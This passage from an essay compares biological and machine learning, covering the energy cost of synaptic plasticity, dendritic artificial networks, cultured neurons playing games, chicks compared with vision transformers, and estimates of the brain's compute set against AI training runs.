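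Experiments on fruit flies measure more directly how much energy learning uses. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* (Li and van Rossum, 2020) summarises several. In 2005 Mery and Kawecki trained flies to make an association in sessions spread out over time, which produces long-term memory, and then took away their food. The trained flies died about 20% sooner than untrained ones. In 2013 Plaçais and Preat found that starving flies stop forming this kind of memory, and that forcing them to form it shortened their lives by 30%. Well-fed flies double their sugar intake while forming long-term memory. Sessions in quick succession produce a less permanent memory that needs no new proteins and much less energy. Something similar may happen in mammals, since there is evidence that low energy suppresses the lasting changes in their synapses but spares the temporary ones.

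If one association costs a fly this much, a brain that stores many has good reason to economise. Li and van Rossum studied how it might do so with a perceptron, a single artificial unit that learns to sort patterns into two classes. They assumed that changing a synapse costs energy in proportion to the size of the change:

M = Σ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(t−1)|

where wᵢ(t) is the strength of synapse i at step t, and the sum runs over all synapses and steps. During training, a correction for one pattern often undoes part of the correction for another. The weights wander about before they reach a solution, and the unit pays for the whole journey. The cheapest possible learner would go straight from the starting weights to the final ones. For P random patterns and N synapses, the wandering costs more than the direct route by a factor of about

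√(πP) / (2 − P/N)

For a unit with 1,000 synapses, the factor is 56 when it learns 1,000 patterns. The factor grows without limit as the number of patterns approaches 2,000, the most such a unit can learn. Li and van Rossum put it at about 900 for 1,900 patterns.

Their remedy, synaptic caching, divides each synapse's strength into a temporary part and a permanent part. Each correction goes into the temporary part, which takes little energy to change but fades. When the temporary part of any synapse grows past a threshold, the cell adds the temporary changes at all its synapses to the permanent parts and starts again. Corrections that cancel one another before then don't use the extra energy that permanent changes require. In a simulated network of spiking neurons, caching saved 80% of the energy under ideal conditions, where temporary changes didn't fade and took no energy to maintain. A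 network with a hidden layer, learning to recognise handwritten digits, used at least 20 times the minimum energy without caching. With caching, its energy use ranged from close to the minimum to as much as without caching, depending on how fast the temporary changes faded and how much energy they took to maintain.

Nobody knows how much energy a real synapse uses for a change of a given size, so the assumed energy rule is a guess. But the result doesn't depend much on the rule's details, and it gives a plausible reason why brains have both fleeting and lasting forms of plasticity. A later paper, *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, compares caching with batching in machine learning, where a program adds up the corrections from many examples before changing the parameters. Batching makes a network's updates less frequent, but doesn't by itself reduce the number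 of examples the network needs.

### Whether scarcity helps learning

In the fly experiments, scarcity made learning worse because hungry flies gave up their long-term memories. Over millions of years, however, scarcity may have led brains to evolve a design that happens to learn well.

Sparse activity is the most obvious candidate for a link between the brain's energy use and how efficiently it learns. The more energy a spike uses relative to silence, the smaller the fraction of neurons that should be active for a brain to represent the most information per unit of energy. Lennie applied earlier theories to his own figures and got an optimum of between 1 and 4%. Sparse activity can protect old memories, as in Wu and Maass's model of the hippocampus, but it can also make it harder to generalize. If two similar experiences activate entirely different cells, what the brain learns from one doesn't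 carry over to the other, and finding a general rule from a few cases depends on that carryover. Sparse activity also isn't unique to brains, since artificial networks often have many inactive units.

*Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* describes artificial networks whose units feed signals back to one another and whose training rewards low energy use. The networks learned to predict the next input and inhibit the activity it would cause, although they weren't explicitly trained to do so. This reduced the energy needed to process the input. Many neuroscientists think that the cortex makes predictions of this kind, so the result is a good demonstration that an energy limit can produce a structured code.

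Whether such a network needs fewer examples is a separate question, because its prediction and inhibition develop during training, which could have taken any number of examples. To answer it, one could train two networks that differ only in whether they have the energy penalty, and count how many examples each needs to reach the same score on a new task.

*Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* addresses the question more directly. Real synapses often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives, and the paper models this randomness in a network that recognises objects in pictures. It uses average synaptic strength as a measure of energy use, and measures performance by how much information the network's output gives about which object is in the picture. The title also claims a benefit for learning. Easing the stability-plasticity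 dilemma would save a learner from relearning what it had forgotten, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the training needed to learn something the first time.

Only Li and van Rossum's work bears directly on the speed of learning, and its results are mixed. When temporary changes to a synapse fade and take a lot of energy to maintain, making them permanent quickly uses the least energy, and the perceptron then sometimes learned faster than one whose temporary changes didn't fade. When temporary changes take little energy to maintain, waiting uses the least energy, but some of what the perceptron has learned fades before it becomes permanent, so it has to see the patterns more times. Over a range of conditions, the threshold can be set to speed up learning or to save energy, but not both. In networks with a hidden layer, Li and van Rossum found the same trade-off and no sign of faster learning.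 Even the perceptron learned faster only in the sense that it needed fewer passes through a fixed set of random patterns, which contain no general rule to discover.

### Twenty years at 20 watts

Over the first 20 years of life, a brain that uses 20 watts consumes

20 watts × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 3.5 million watt-hours

or 3.5 megawatt-hours. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, put the training of a frontier language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours, which is about 14,000 times as much.

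The gap is smaller for smaller models. Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy used by the whole body, on the grounds that it helps gather experience. A body running at 100 watts for 25 years uses about 22 megawatt-hours, which he estimates is enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters. But training energy also depends on the amount of text. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take an H100 about 250,000 hours at full speed, or roughly 175 megawatt-hours at 700 watts.

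The frontier model also reads far more than a person does. By the earlier estimate, someone hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood:

| Learner | Energy | Tokens | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 years | 3.5 megawatt-hours | 200 million | 63 joules |
| Frontier model, training | 50 gigawatt-hours | 10 to 100 trillion | 2 to 18 joules |

By this measure the model uses less energy per token than the brain does, and its total energy use is enormous because it needs so many tokens. But the brain doesn't use its 20 watts only for words. If we instead count the information a child receives through the eyes, using Knoche's estimate, the brain uses about three millionths of a joule per bit by age twelve. The model, trained on the largest open text collections, would use about one joule per bit. Changing only what counts as data turns a comparison that favoured the model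 into one that favours the brain by a factor of several hundred thousand.

Trained models are also economical with words. At a typical speaking rate of 200 words a minute, a brain uses 6 joules per word, and Olin-Ammentorp found that language models on chips such as the H100 use less. They manage this by answering many people at once. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it can use each fetch for a whole batch of requests. If k is the energy for the fetch and m the extra energy for each request, the energy per token with b requests in a batch is roughly

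(mb + k) / b

A larger batch divides k among more requests but makes replies slower. It changes neither what the model knows nor how much text it needed in training. Similarly, a chip that used a tenth of the power would cut the electricity bill for training to a tenth, but the model would need just as much data.

Learning from less data can also take more energy. The q0 ensemble discussed earlier, for example, learned from much less text, but only by making hundreds of passes through it. Energy efficiency is performance per joule and sample efficiency is performance per example, and a method can improve either one while worsening the other.

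Zador and colleagues treat AI's high energy use and high data use as one problem caused by computer architecture. They point out that computers keep memory and processing apart, so moving data takes more energy than the arithmetic, while synapses both store and process information. This explains the energy use well, but it doesn't explain why a child can learn what a dog is after seeing only a handful. A chip that stored and processed data in the same place could still run the same training algorithm on the same millions of pictures.

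Evolution may have favoured brains that learn from fewer attempts, even if they use more energy, because an animal has to feed and protect its whole body while it practises. Human children's brains use up to half of the body's energy supply, which fits this explanation better than the idea that humans learn well because energy was scarce.

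## Direct tests in richer networks, cultured neurons and animals

If richer neurons make learning efficient, a learner with them should need less experience than an otherwise similar learner without them. Researchers have tested this in artificial networks, living neurons grown on chips, and animals. The learners they compare usually differ in other ways too, so the results are only limited evidence about the effect of richer neurons.

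### Artificial networks with dendrites

Artificial networks allow the cleanest test. An experimenter can build one network from richer units and another from ordinary ones, then train both on progressively fewer examples, with the same learning rule and the same total computation. If richer units improve sample efficiency, the ordinary network's performance should drop first.

Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, ran part of this test. They gave each artificial neuron several dendrites. A dendrite adds up its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function, and the cell body does the same with the outputs of its own dendrites. In the versions closest to biology, each dendrite receives only 16 pixels of a picture. The rival was a fully connected network with two hidden layers. These are the best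 average accuracies each type reached on five sets of small pictures:

| Pictures | Ordinary network | Network with dendrites |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Clothing | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Japanese characters | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Letters and digits | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| Animals and vehicles, in colour | 49.1% | 57.0% |

The networks with dendrites were slightly better on four sets and clearly better on the fifth. They could also match the best ordinary network while using 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters.

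Much of that saving follows directly from the wiring. Take a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and ten possible answers. A fully connected network has

784 × 512 + 512 × 256 + 256 × 10 = 535,040 weights

If the 512 units are dendrites with 16 inputs each, and each one connects to a single cell body, the network has

512 × 16 + 512 + 256 × 10 = 11,264 weights

or about 47 times fewer. Every dendrite here is an ordinary artificial unit, so the whole thing is an ordinary network with most of its connections missing. Chavlis and Poirazi also tried networks whose missing connections were chosen at random. With the same restricted inputs, these came close to the networks with dendrites, though the tree-like arrangement kept a small lead. Engineers have also used local inputs for decades in convolutional networks, which score well above 90% on the colour pictures. So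 the experiment supports a particular wiring pattern more than it supports a unit that computes more.

It also measured savings in parameters, and a network with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily need fewer examples. Both types of network learned from the full training sets, which included 54,000 pictures for the digits. The closest evidence on sample efficiency concerns overfitting, in which a network fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. The ordinary networks overfitted as they grew, but the networks with dendrites didn't. Standard remedies, such as stopping the training early, helped the ordinary networks but didn't close the gap. A network that overfits less might well learn more from a small set of pictures, but that needs a separate test. The networks with dendrites also took extra arithmetic to train, because the software had to remove the missing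 connections again after every step.

The largest difference appeared when the pictures arrived one category at a time, which tends to make a network forget the earlier categories. On the clothing pictures, the best network with dendrites scored 59.7% and the ordinary one 28.5%. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) describes a similar benefit when one network learns several tasks by trial and error. A three-layer network with dendrites far outperformed an ordinary three-layer network that had 500,000 more parameters. The paper attributes this to interference, in which the corrections for one task undo those for another, and argues that adding hidden units can't fix it. The network with dendrites also kept most of its units silent at any moment, so dendrites may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a learner that forgets less needs less repetition, and this is the best reason so far to think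 that dendrite-like units could reduce the amount of experience needed to learn.

*Network model with internal complexity bridges artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (He et al., 2024) used another kind of richer unit, the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which produces spikes from equations for the cell's ion channels. It showed that a network of these neurons can be equivalent to a larger network of much simpler spiking neurons. The smaller network doesn't necessarily need less computation, because each of its neurons takes more to simulate. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated in 2004 that simulating a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron for a millisecond takes about 1,200 FLOP, compared with about 5 for the simplest spiking model. The equivalence also suggests that enough simple units can replace the complicated ones.

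None of these three studies held total computation fixed while varying the number of examples. Software such as *BrainFuse* (2026), which combines realistic neuron models with standard AI methods, should make that experiment easier to run.

### Neurons that play Pong

A culture of living neurons has real cells, with their ion channels and chemistry, but lacks the brain's layout. If the cells themselves make learning efficient, a culture should improve faster than an artificial network with the same experience. Even if it clearly did, there could be other explanations, because a culture also has its own learning rule and far more units than the programs it has been compared with.

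Cortical Labs, an Australian company that builds computers containing living neurons, produced the best-known comparisons. Its first result, published in October 2022, was that neurons on a chip could learn the video game Pong within minutes (Scientific American, *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*). In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) then compared such cultures with reinforcement learning programs.

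Each culture had about a million cells, taken from mouse embryos or grown from human stem cells. Pulses at eight electrodes showed where the ball was relative to the paddle, and spikes in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, the cells received a short burst of regular pulses. After a miss, they received four seconds of random stimulation, followed by four seconds of rest. In theory, neurons reorganise their activity in ways that make their input more predictable.

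A culture played about 70 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the researchers gave three standard programs 70 rallies each and repeated this with 150 new networks per program. In the last 15 minutes, the cultures averaged longer rallies than any of the programs, and only the cultures had improved significantly on their average from the first five minutes. The human cells improved most in relative terms, partly because they started badly. In at least two of the three set-ups, they had fewer long rallies than any program in the first five minutes.

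Seventy rallies is very little for these programs, which start from random parameters and have no model of the game. In *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency in a Simulated Gameworld*, an earlier version of the work, Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024) trained the programs for 11,000 rallies, and all three learned. In the 2025 version, they trained them for tens of thousands, and the programs eventually overtook the cultures, but with far more experience. However, these were well-known algorithms with a reputation for needing a lot of data, and Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that programs with a learned model can do better. EfficientZero V2, which learns each Atari game from about two hours of play, would have been a more demanding comparison.

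The programs' inputs may also have put them at a disadvantage. In the main version, they received the difference between two successive pictures of 40 by 40 pixels, so they had to learn to see while learning to play. To check whether this explained their poor results, the researchers replaced the pictures with a few numbers, and the programs did even worse. But the numbers, as described, left out information a player needs. One set gave the changes in the ball's and paddle's positions since the last frame, which don't show whether the ball is above or below the paddle. Another gave the ball's position but not the paddle's. A program with no memory would struggle to play from either set, however efficiently it learned, so this check doesn't rule out an unfair disadvantage.

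Another program learned faster than the standard programs on ordinary hardware, which is evidence against the idea that living cells are essential. It used active inference, a method in which the learner acts to make its input match its predictions, and it also learned from actions it could have taken but didn't. The researchers take this result as support for a better learning rule.

### Following a smell

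The company's 2026 experiment has stronger controls. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), from Cortical Labs and a Honda research institute, had cultures guide a simulated creature to food on a grid of 36 squares. At each step, a sensor gave one of three readings, depending on whether the smell was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The culture received pulses at the frequency assigned to that reading. The creature then turned left, moved forward or turned right, depending on which of three regions of the culture was most active.

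The researchers tried about 1,300 ways of stimulating the cells, over 4,000 hours of play, and found 12 that consistently produced learning. They also tuned the comparison program, a network with eight hidden units, by testing about 9,500 settings. With 150 steps in a single session, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the best programs. With the same 150 steps split into five episodes, separated by two-minute rests, the ratio was 1.25. The program needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures.

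The cells clearly contributed to the performance. In the best cultures, the share of moves that matched the sensor rose from 39% in the first episode to 53% in the fifth, with a dip in between. Guessing gives 33%. When the researchers ran the same procedure on a dish with liquid but no cells, the share stayed near 10%. The rise to 53% probably overstates the improvement, though, because it describes the top 1% of settings, which were chosen by their scores in the same trials, and that selects for luck as well as skill. Among the top 10% of settings, the share rose only from 35% to 42%.

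Two features of the contest put the program at a disadvantage. To match the cultures, the program learned from each step only once, whereas the original version of its algorithm stores its experience and reuses it many times. Such reuse is one of the main ways to substitute computation for data. The task is also simple enough for a lookup table. With three readings and three moves, the table has nine entries, and a program could probably fill it in within a few dozen steps. Zhou and colleagues left out methods of this kind because they wanted a rival with more complex learning dynamics. That choice is reasonable for studying how cultures learn, but to support a claim about sample efficiency, the cultures would have to beat the simplest learner that can do the task.

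Even taken at face value, a fourfold advantage is modest, about what Kim and colleagues got from language models by training five networks instead of one.

The more famous demonstration of 2026, in which neurons played the shooting game Doom, is harder to interpret. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, connected about 200,000 human neurons to a standard learning algorithm. Scientific American reports that the combination did better than the algorithm alone, which suggests that the cells contributed something. But *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) cites a warning in Cole's documentation. The software that translates spikes into moves is trainable, and Cole found that it "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it begins to choose the moves itself. Cole included settings that replace its output with zeros or random numbers, so others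 can check how much the cells matter. The demonstration would be convincing if play got worse when simulated noise replaced the cells' spikes and nothing else changed.

*Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*, a 2026 review, lists the quality and consistency of cultures and the reproducibility of findings among the field's open problems. For now, the cultures are good evidence that living neurons can adapt quickly with almost no preparation, but they don't show how much of this comes from each neuron's internal computation, its learning rule or the number of neurons. Researchers could begin to separate these effects by simulating a culture of point neurons with the same number of cells and the same plasticity, and having it play the same game.

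### Newborn chicks and vision transformers

Animals learn with whole brains, so it is harder to tell what causes a difference in performance. But an experimenter can raise a newborn animal, such as a chick, in an environment so simple that a computer can reproduce nearly everything it sees. If neurons like the chick's are needed to learn from so little experience, an artificial network in a simulation of the same environment should fail to learn what the chick does.

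In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) made this comparison with chicks that Justin Wood had raised for an earlier study. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber with a single virtual object, which rotated through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the object appeared on one wall from a new angle and an unfamiliar object appeared on the opposite wall. Chicks tend to stay near the object they grew up with, so the time they spent on each side showed whether they recognised it. They recognised it from all 11 new ranges of viewpoint. The test is hard because a change of angle can alter the picture more than a change of object does.

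The researchers then rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and moved a simulated chick around in it, collecting 80,000 pictures from its point of view. They used these to train vision transformers, which apply the standard design for language models to images and are reputed to need enormous datasets. The networks had no labels at this stage and learned by treating pictures less than a third of a second apart as views of the same thing. Most versions recognised the object from new angles as well as the chicks or better. Convolutional networks scored about 7 percentage points higher than the best type of transformer.

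The experiment matched the surroundings without matching the number of pictures, because nobody knows how to count a chick's. Pandey and colleagues suggest a rough figure of ten a second. For a chick that is awake half the time, that makes

10 × 43,200 ≈ 430,000 pictures a day

or about 3 million in the first week. The transformers had fewer than a thirtieth as many, though they went through them 100 times. On this count they were more sample-efficient than the chicks, at least for this one skill.

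To get an answer from a trained network, the researchers added a simple classifier and trained it on 11,000 labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoint. This gave the networks an advantage, because the chicks had no labels and hadn't seen the second object before the test. But the networks still did far better than chance when the labelled pictures came from a single range, and a version with no labels beat chance too. The chicks' score may also understate what they knew, since a chick can recognise an object and still walk away from it.

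The apparent difference in data needs largely disappeared once the machine received a continuous stream of views from a moving body instead of unrelated photographs. Ordinary artificial units were enough in this case, though object recognition is only a small part of what chicks and other animals learn.

### What bees and birds add

A honeybee has about a million neurons, and a person has some 86,000 times as many. After a single pairing of a smell with sugar, many honeybees will stick out their tongues at the smell alone, and a few pairings can leave a memory that lasts for days. In 2017 Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a marked spot for a reward. Other bumblebees learned the task after watching a trained bee a few times, and often used a nearer ball than the one they had seen it move.

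This counts against the view that brain size explains efficient learning. Learning in few trials with few neurons is what one would expect if each neuron did a lot of computation. But bees have inherited a brain suited to flowers, and their simpler feats don't seem to need complicated cells. Also in 2017, Peng and Chittka simulated the part of a bee's brain that learns smells, using simple model neurons, and reproduced several forms of learning that had looked sophisticated. In this circuit, each smell reaches a large set of cells but only a few respond, and a reward signal then changes the connections of those few. A circuit for smells doesn't explain ball-rolling, which combines watching, moving and a goal.

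Birds provide a test of whether efficient learning takes a lot of energy per neuron. In 2022 von Eugen and colleagues measured glucose use in pigeon brains and found that, on average, each neuron uses about a third as much as a typical mammalian neuron. Bird neurons are small and closely packed, so a parrot or a crow can have as many in its forebrain as some monkeys have in much larger forebrains. Crows and parrots match apes on several tests of problem-solving.

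If clever learning required neurons to use as much energy as a mammal's, birds should be much worse at it than they are. However, the energy measurement comes from pigeons, while the most impressive learning has been seen in other birds, whose neurons might use more. The measurement also doesn't show how much a bird neuron computes, because a small cell can save energy by having shorter fibres and less membrane while still doing a lot of computation on its inputs.

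### The evolutionary argument

Comparing species is also relevant to the earlier objection that monkeys have neurons much like ours but don't learn algebra. Mice, monkeys and people all have pyramidal cells with branching dendrites, NMDA receptors and plateau potentials. If neurons are broadly alike across species, the human advantage must come from something else, such as their number, their wiring, the length of childhood, or language and teaching.

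The proper test of whether neurons give all brains, not just human ones, an advantage over machines is to compare an animal with an artificial network that has the same experience. The chick experiment made this comparison and found no advantage for the chicks.

In the Pong cultures, human cells improved more than mouse cells in relative terms, but this may not reflect a difference between the species. The human cells were grown from stem cells in a dish and the mouse cells came from living embryos, so the result could be due to the preparation or to the human cells' poor initial performance.

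A defender can also deny that neurons are alike across species. Human pyramidal cells are larger than those of rats and, as Aizenbud and colleagues showed, harder to imitate. In 2021 Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues compared large pyramidal cells from ten species of mammal. In nine of them, bigger cells had more ion channels, so that the total in a given volume of brain stayed about the same. Human cells were the exception, with far fewer channels than their size predicts. This is a real difference in the type of cell, and a rare one because it separates humans from monkeys as well as rodents. But ion channels make much of a dendrite's extra computation possible, so having fewer of them doesn't obviously make a neuron compute more. The researchers suggested that having fewer channels saves energy, which the brain can use for something else, such as more synapses.

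### Neuron size and test scores

If neurons help to explain human learning, people whose neurons differ might also differ in how well they learn. Goriounova and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, looked for such a link in patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. The patients had taken IQ tests before their operations, in which surgeons had to remove some healthy tissue from the temporal lobe to reach the diseased part. The researchers could therefore compare each patient's score with the shape and behaviour of that patient's neurons.

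Patients with higher scores had pyramidal cells with longer dendrites. The correlation was about 0.5, so dendrite length accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Their cells also kept producing fast-rising spikes during repeated firing, while the spikes of patients with lower scores slowed down more. In a computer model, larger dendrites and faster spikes let a cell follow rapid changes in its input more precisely. This is a plausible mechanism for the result, which is the most direct link so far between the properties of single neurons and human ability.

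The samples were small. The finding about dendrites rests on 72 cells from 25 patients, or about three per patient, from a cortex that has billions. With 25 people, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.1 and 0.75. The finding about spikes comes from 31 patients. All of them were ill enough to need brain surgery, and the cells came from one region.

The correlation could also arise because a stimulating life produces both longer dendrites and higher scores. Rats grow more dendritic branches when they live in cages with toys and companions. Patients with larger cells may also have more synapses, in which case the correlation would support the explanation from brain size as much as the one from richer neurons.

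A much larger study from the same year seems to point the other way. Genç and colleagues scanned 259 healthy adults and found that people with higher scores on a reasoning test had less densely packed and less branched dendrites, which they interpreted as sparse, efficient wiring. The scans estimate how much of a small volume of tissue dendrites fill, and can't show the size of any single cell. Large cells with wide spacing could produce both results, so neither study refutes the other. But anyone who cites the first as evidence that bigger dendritic trees make people clever also has to account for the second.

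An IQ test also measures how well someone solves problems after decades of experience, not how few examples they need to learn. Nobody has yet checked whether patients with larger neurons learn a new skill in fewer trials. The differences between patients are also small compared with the gap the theory is meant to explain, since even those with the shortest dendrites learned to talk from the number of words a child hears.

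## What replication would cost if neurons do compute more

Suppose neurons do compute more than artificial units, and that this helps people learn. That would make human-like learning hard to build only if engineers couldn't afford to reproduce the extra computation or find a cheaper substitute. To see whether they could, we can estimate how much computation a brain does while a person grows up and compare it with the computation developers already use to train AI models.

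### Estimates for the whole brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as a plausible range for matching what the human brain can do. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about what one H100 performs, is more likely than not to be enough. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These estimates assume that the right software already exists, and he says it may be very hard to create.

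The range comes from counting the spikes that arrive at the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, on the assumption that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

Carlsmith then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. One FLOP is enough to add a weight to a running total, and the rest allows for complications. Divided among 10¹¹ neurons, this budget gives each neuron 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s. The upper figure is roughly enough to simulate the ion channels of a neuron without branches, which Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more detail than necessary.

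Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Estimates based on deep networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells are higher, at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and scaling up the deep-network estimates gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith takes the higher numbers as weak evidence that his range is too low. Moravec left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion, but the deep networks may also use far more computation than the job takes.

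Overall, Carlsmith found the arguments for going below his range more convincing than those for going above it, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's signals, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. But he points out that it is easier to show that a given amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

These estimates date from 2020, and later work has changed the high end most. Replacing the seven-layer network with the leaky memory neuron of 2023 reduces the compute needed to imitate every cell from about 10²¹ FLOP/s to about 2 × 10¹⁸. That is still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range, but it is the compute needed to predict each cell's spikes to the millisecond, and the brain's abilities may not depend on that much precision.

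### A lifetime of computation

A trained system takes far less computation to run than it took to train. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that classifies a picture with about 10¹⁰ FLOP but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. For a person, the closest equivalent to training compute is lifetime compute, an estimate of the operations the brain performs while the person grows up and learns. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so multiplying each rate by 10⁹ gives the lifetime compute.

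The table lists these totals with estimates for large AI training runs. The estimates for runs up to 2025 come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used to train AI models. Its figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

| Total FLOP | A brain over 30 years | An AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | at 10¹³ FLOP/s | |
| 10²⁴ | at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | | GPT-4 (2023) |
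| 10²⁶ | at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | | Claude Opus 4 (2025) |
| 4.6 × 10²⁶ | | Grok-3 (2025) |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | | Grok 4 (2025) |
| about 10²⁷ | | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | a leaky memory neuron for every cell | |
| 2 × 10³⁰ | a seven-layer network for every cell | |

Epoch AI describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run, in a summary that doesn't mention GPT-6 Astra. The New York Times, as quoted in Parekh's *AI: AI Loops 101* (2026), puts Astra's training at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. At about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the chips could have performed 1.9 to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at full speed. Large training runs often achieve around 40% of that, which would be about 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, consistent with the Times figure.

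Developers have therefore already used more computation than Carlsmith estimates a human lifetime takes. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times his best guess, and by 2025 developers had passed the top of his range. Imitating every neuron with the leaky memory model would take only about twice as much computation as training Astra, and a large company could supply any of these amounts.

The seven-layer version would take about 2,000 times as much computation as Astra did. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would reach the required amount in about five years. Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was closer to threefold a year, and at that rate it would take about seven years. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov forecasts 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP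 for the largest models of 2031, about a ninth of the amount required. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national effort that spends $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of the American economy as NASA received at the peak of the Apollo programme. That would allow a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is also far too small.

The two bottom rows also leave out the computation needed for learning. If learning tripled the total, as it does in ordinary AI training, the leaky memory row would rise to 6 × 10²⁷, about a year's growth beyond Astra at the fivefold rate.

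Developers have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train single models that still need vastly more text than a child does. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, that is enough computation for human learning, so the models must lack something else. But developers mostly use their computation to put a huge amount of text through networks much smaller than a brain, so these models don't show what the same amount of computation could do with a brain-sized network and a child's experience.

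### Copying and substituting

Carlsmith explains the difference between copying and substituting by imagining someone who wants to build a brick bridge but has only a steel bridge to study. The builder can work out how many bricks would do what the steel does. That many should be enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

To copy a neuron's behaviour, a programmer has to reproduce its whole input-output function, including details that may have no effect on learning, because it is risky to leave out a detail without knowing what it does. A substitute only has to learn equally well from the same experience, so the amount of computation it needs depends on the task rather than on how the cell performs it.

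A computer chip shows how far apart the two costs can be. Suppose that an engineer who didn't know what an H100 was for simulated each of its 80 billion transistors through a billion cycles a second, using one operation per cycle for each of the 22 parameters in the rough physical description mentioned earlier:

8×10¹⁰ × 10⁹ × 22 ≈ 1.8×10²¹ FLOP/s

This is almost exactly the computation needed to imitate every neuron in the brain with a seven-layer network. But another H100 could do the chip's job at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the simulation would take nearly two million times as much computation as the job itself. Simulating a brain may not be as wasteful as simulating a chip, but the example shows that a system can take a great deal of computation to imitate even if its work requires far less.

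Substitutes that take little computation already exist for several of the neuron's abilities, including XOR, one-shot storage and the delivery of error signals. These substitutes may miss something important, and nobody has combined them into a machine that learns like a person. Still, they are some evidence against the idea that what neurons do inherently takes a lot of computation.

A substitute could still need as much computing power as a copy if cells were physically good at something that ordinary chips are bad at. Quantum computers, for example, could factor very large numbers far faster than any known method on a conventional computer. If learning depended on a similar problem that the physics of the cell solved directly, there might be no program that could solve it efficiently on an ordinary chip. This is possible, but dendrites, as neuroscientists currently describe them, mostly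 combine signals that fade, add up or cross a threshold, and chips can easily compute all of these.

One advantage of copying a neuron is that it might work even if nobody understands why, whereas a substitute requires someone to work out what the neuron contributes or a training process that finds it. However, a copy of the input-output function alone wouldn't learn. The programmer would also have to copy the cell's plasticity, which neuroscientists know much less about.

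### Memory and data movement

A computer also has to store the brain's synapses and move their values to wherever it does the arithmetic. At two bytes each, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 200 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 2,500 of them to hold the synapses, even if a single one could do the arithmetic. Carlsmith recounts that Eugene Izhikevich had no room to store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in a large brain simulation, and had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

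If synapses have hidden variables, simulating them takes more memory. With the 30 variables per synapse that Kaplanis and colleagues used, the total would be 6,000 terabytes, which is the memory of 75,000 H100s. OpenAI used more chips than that for Astra.

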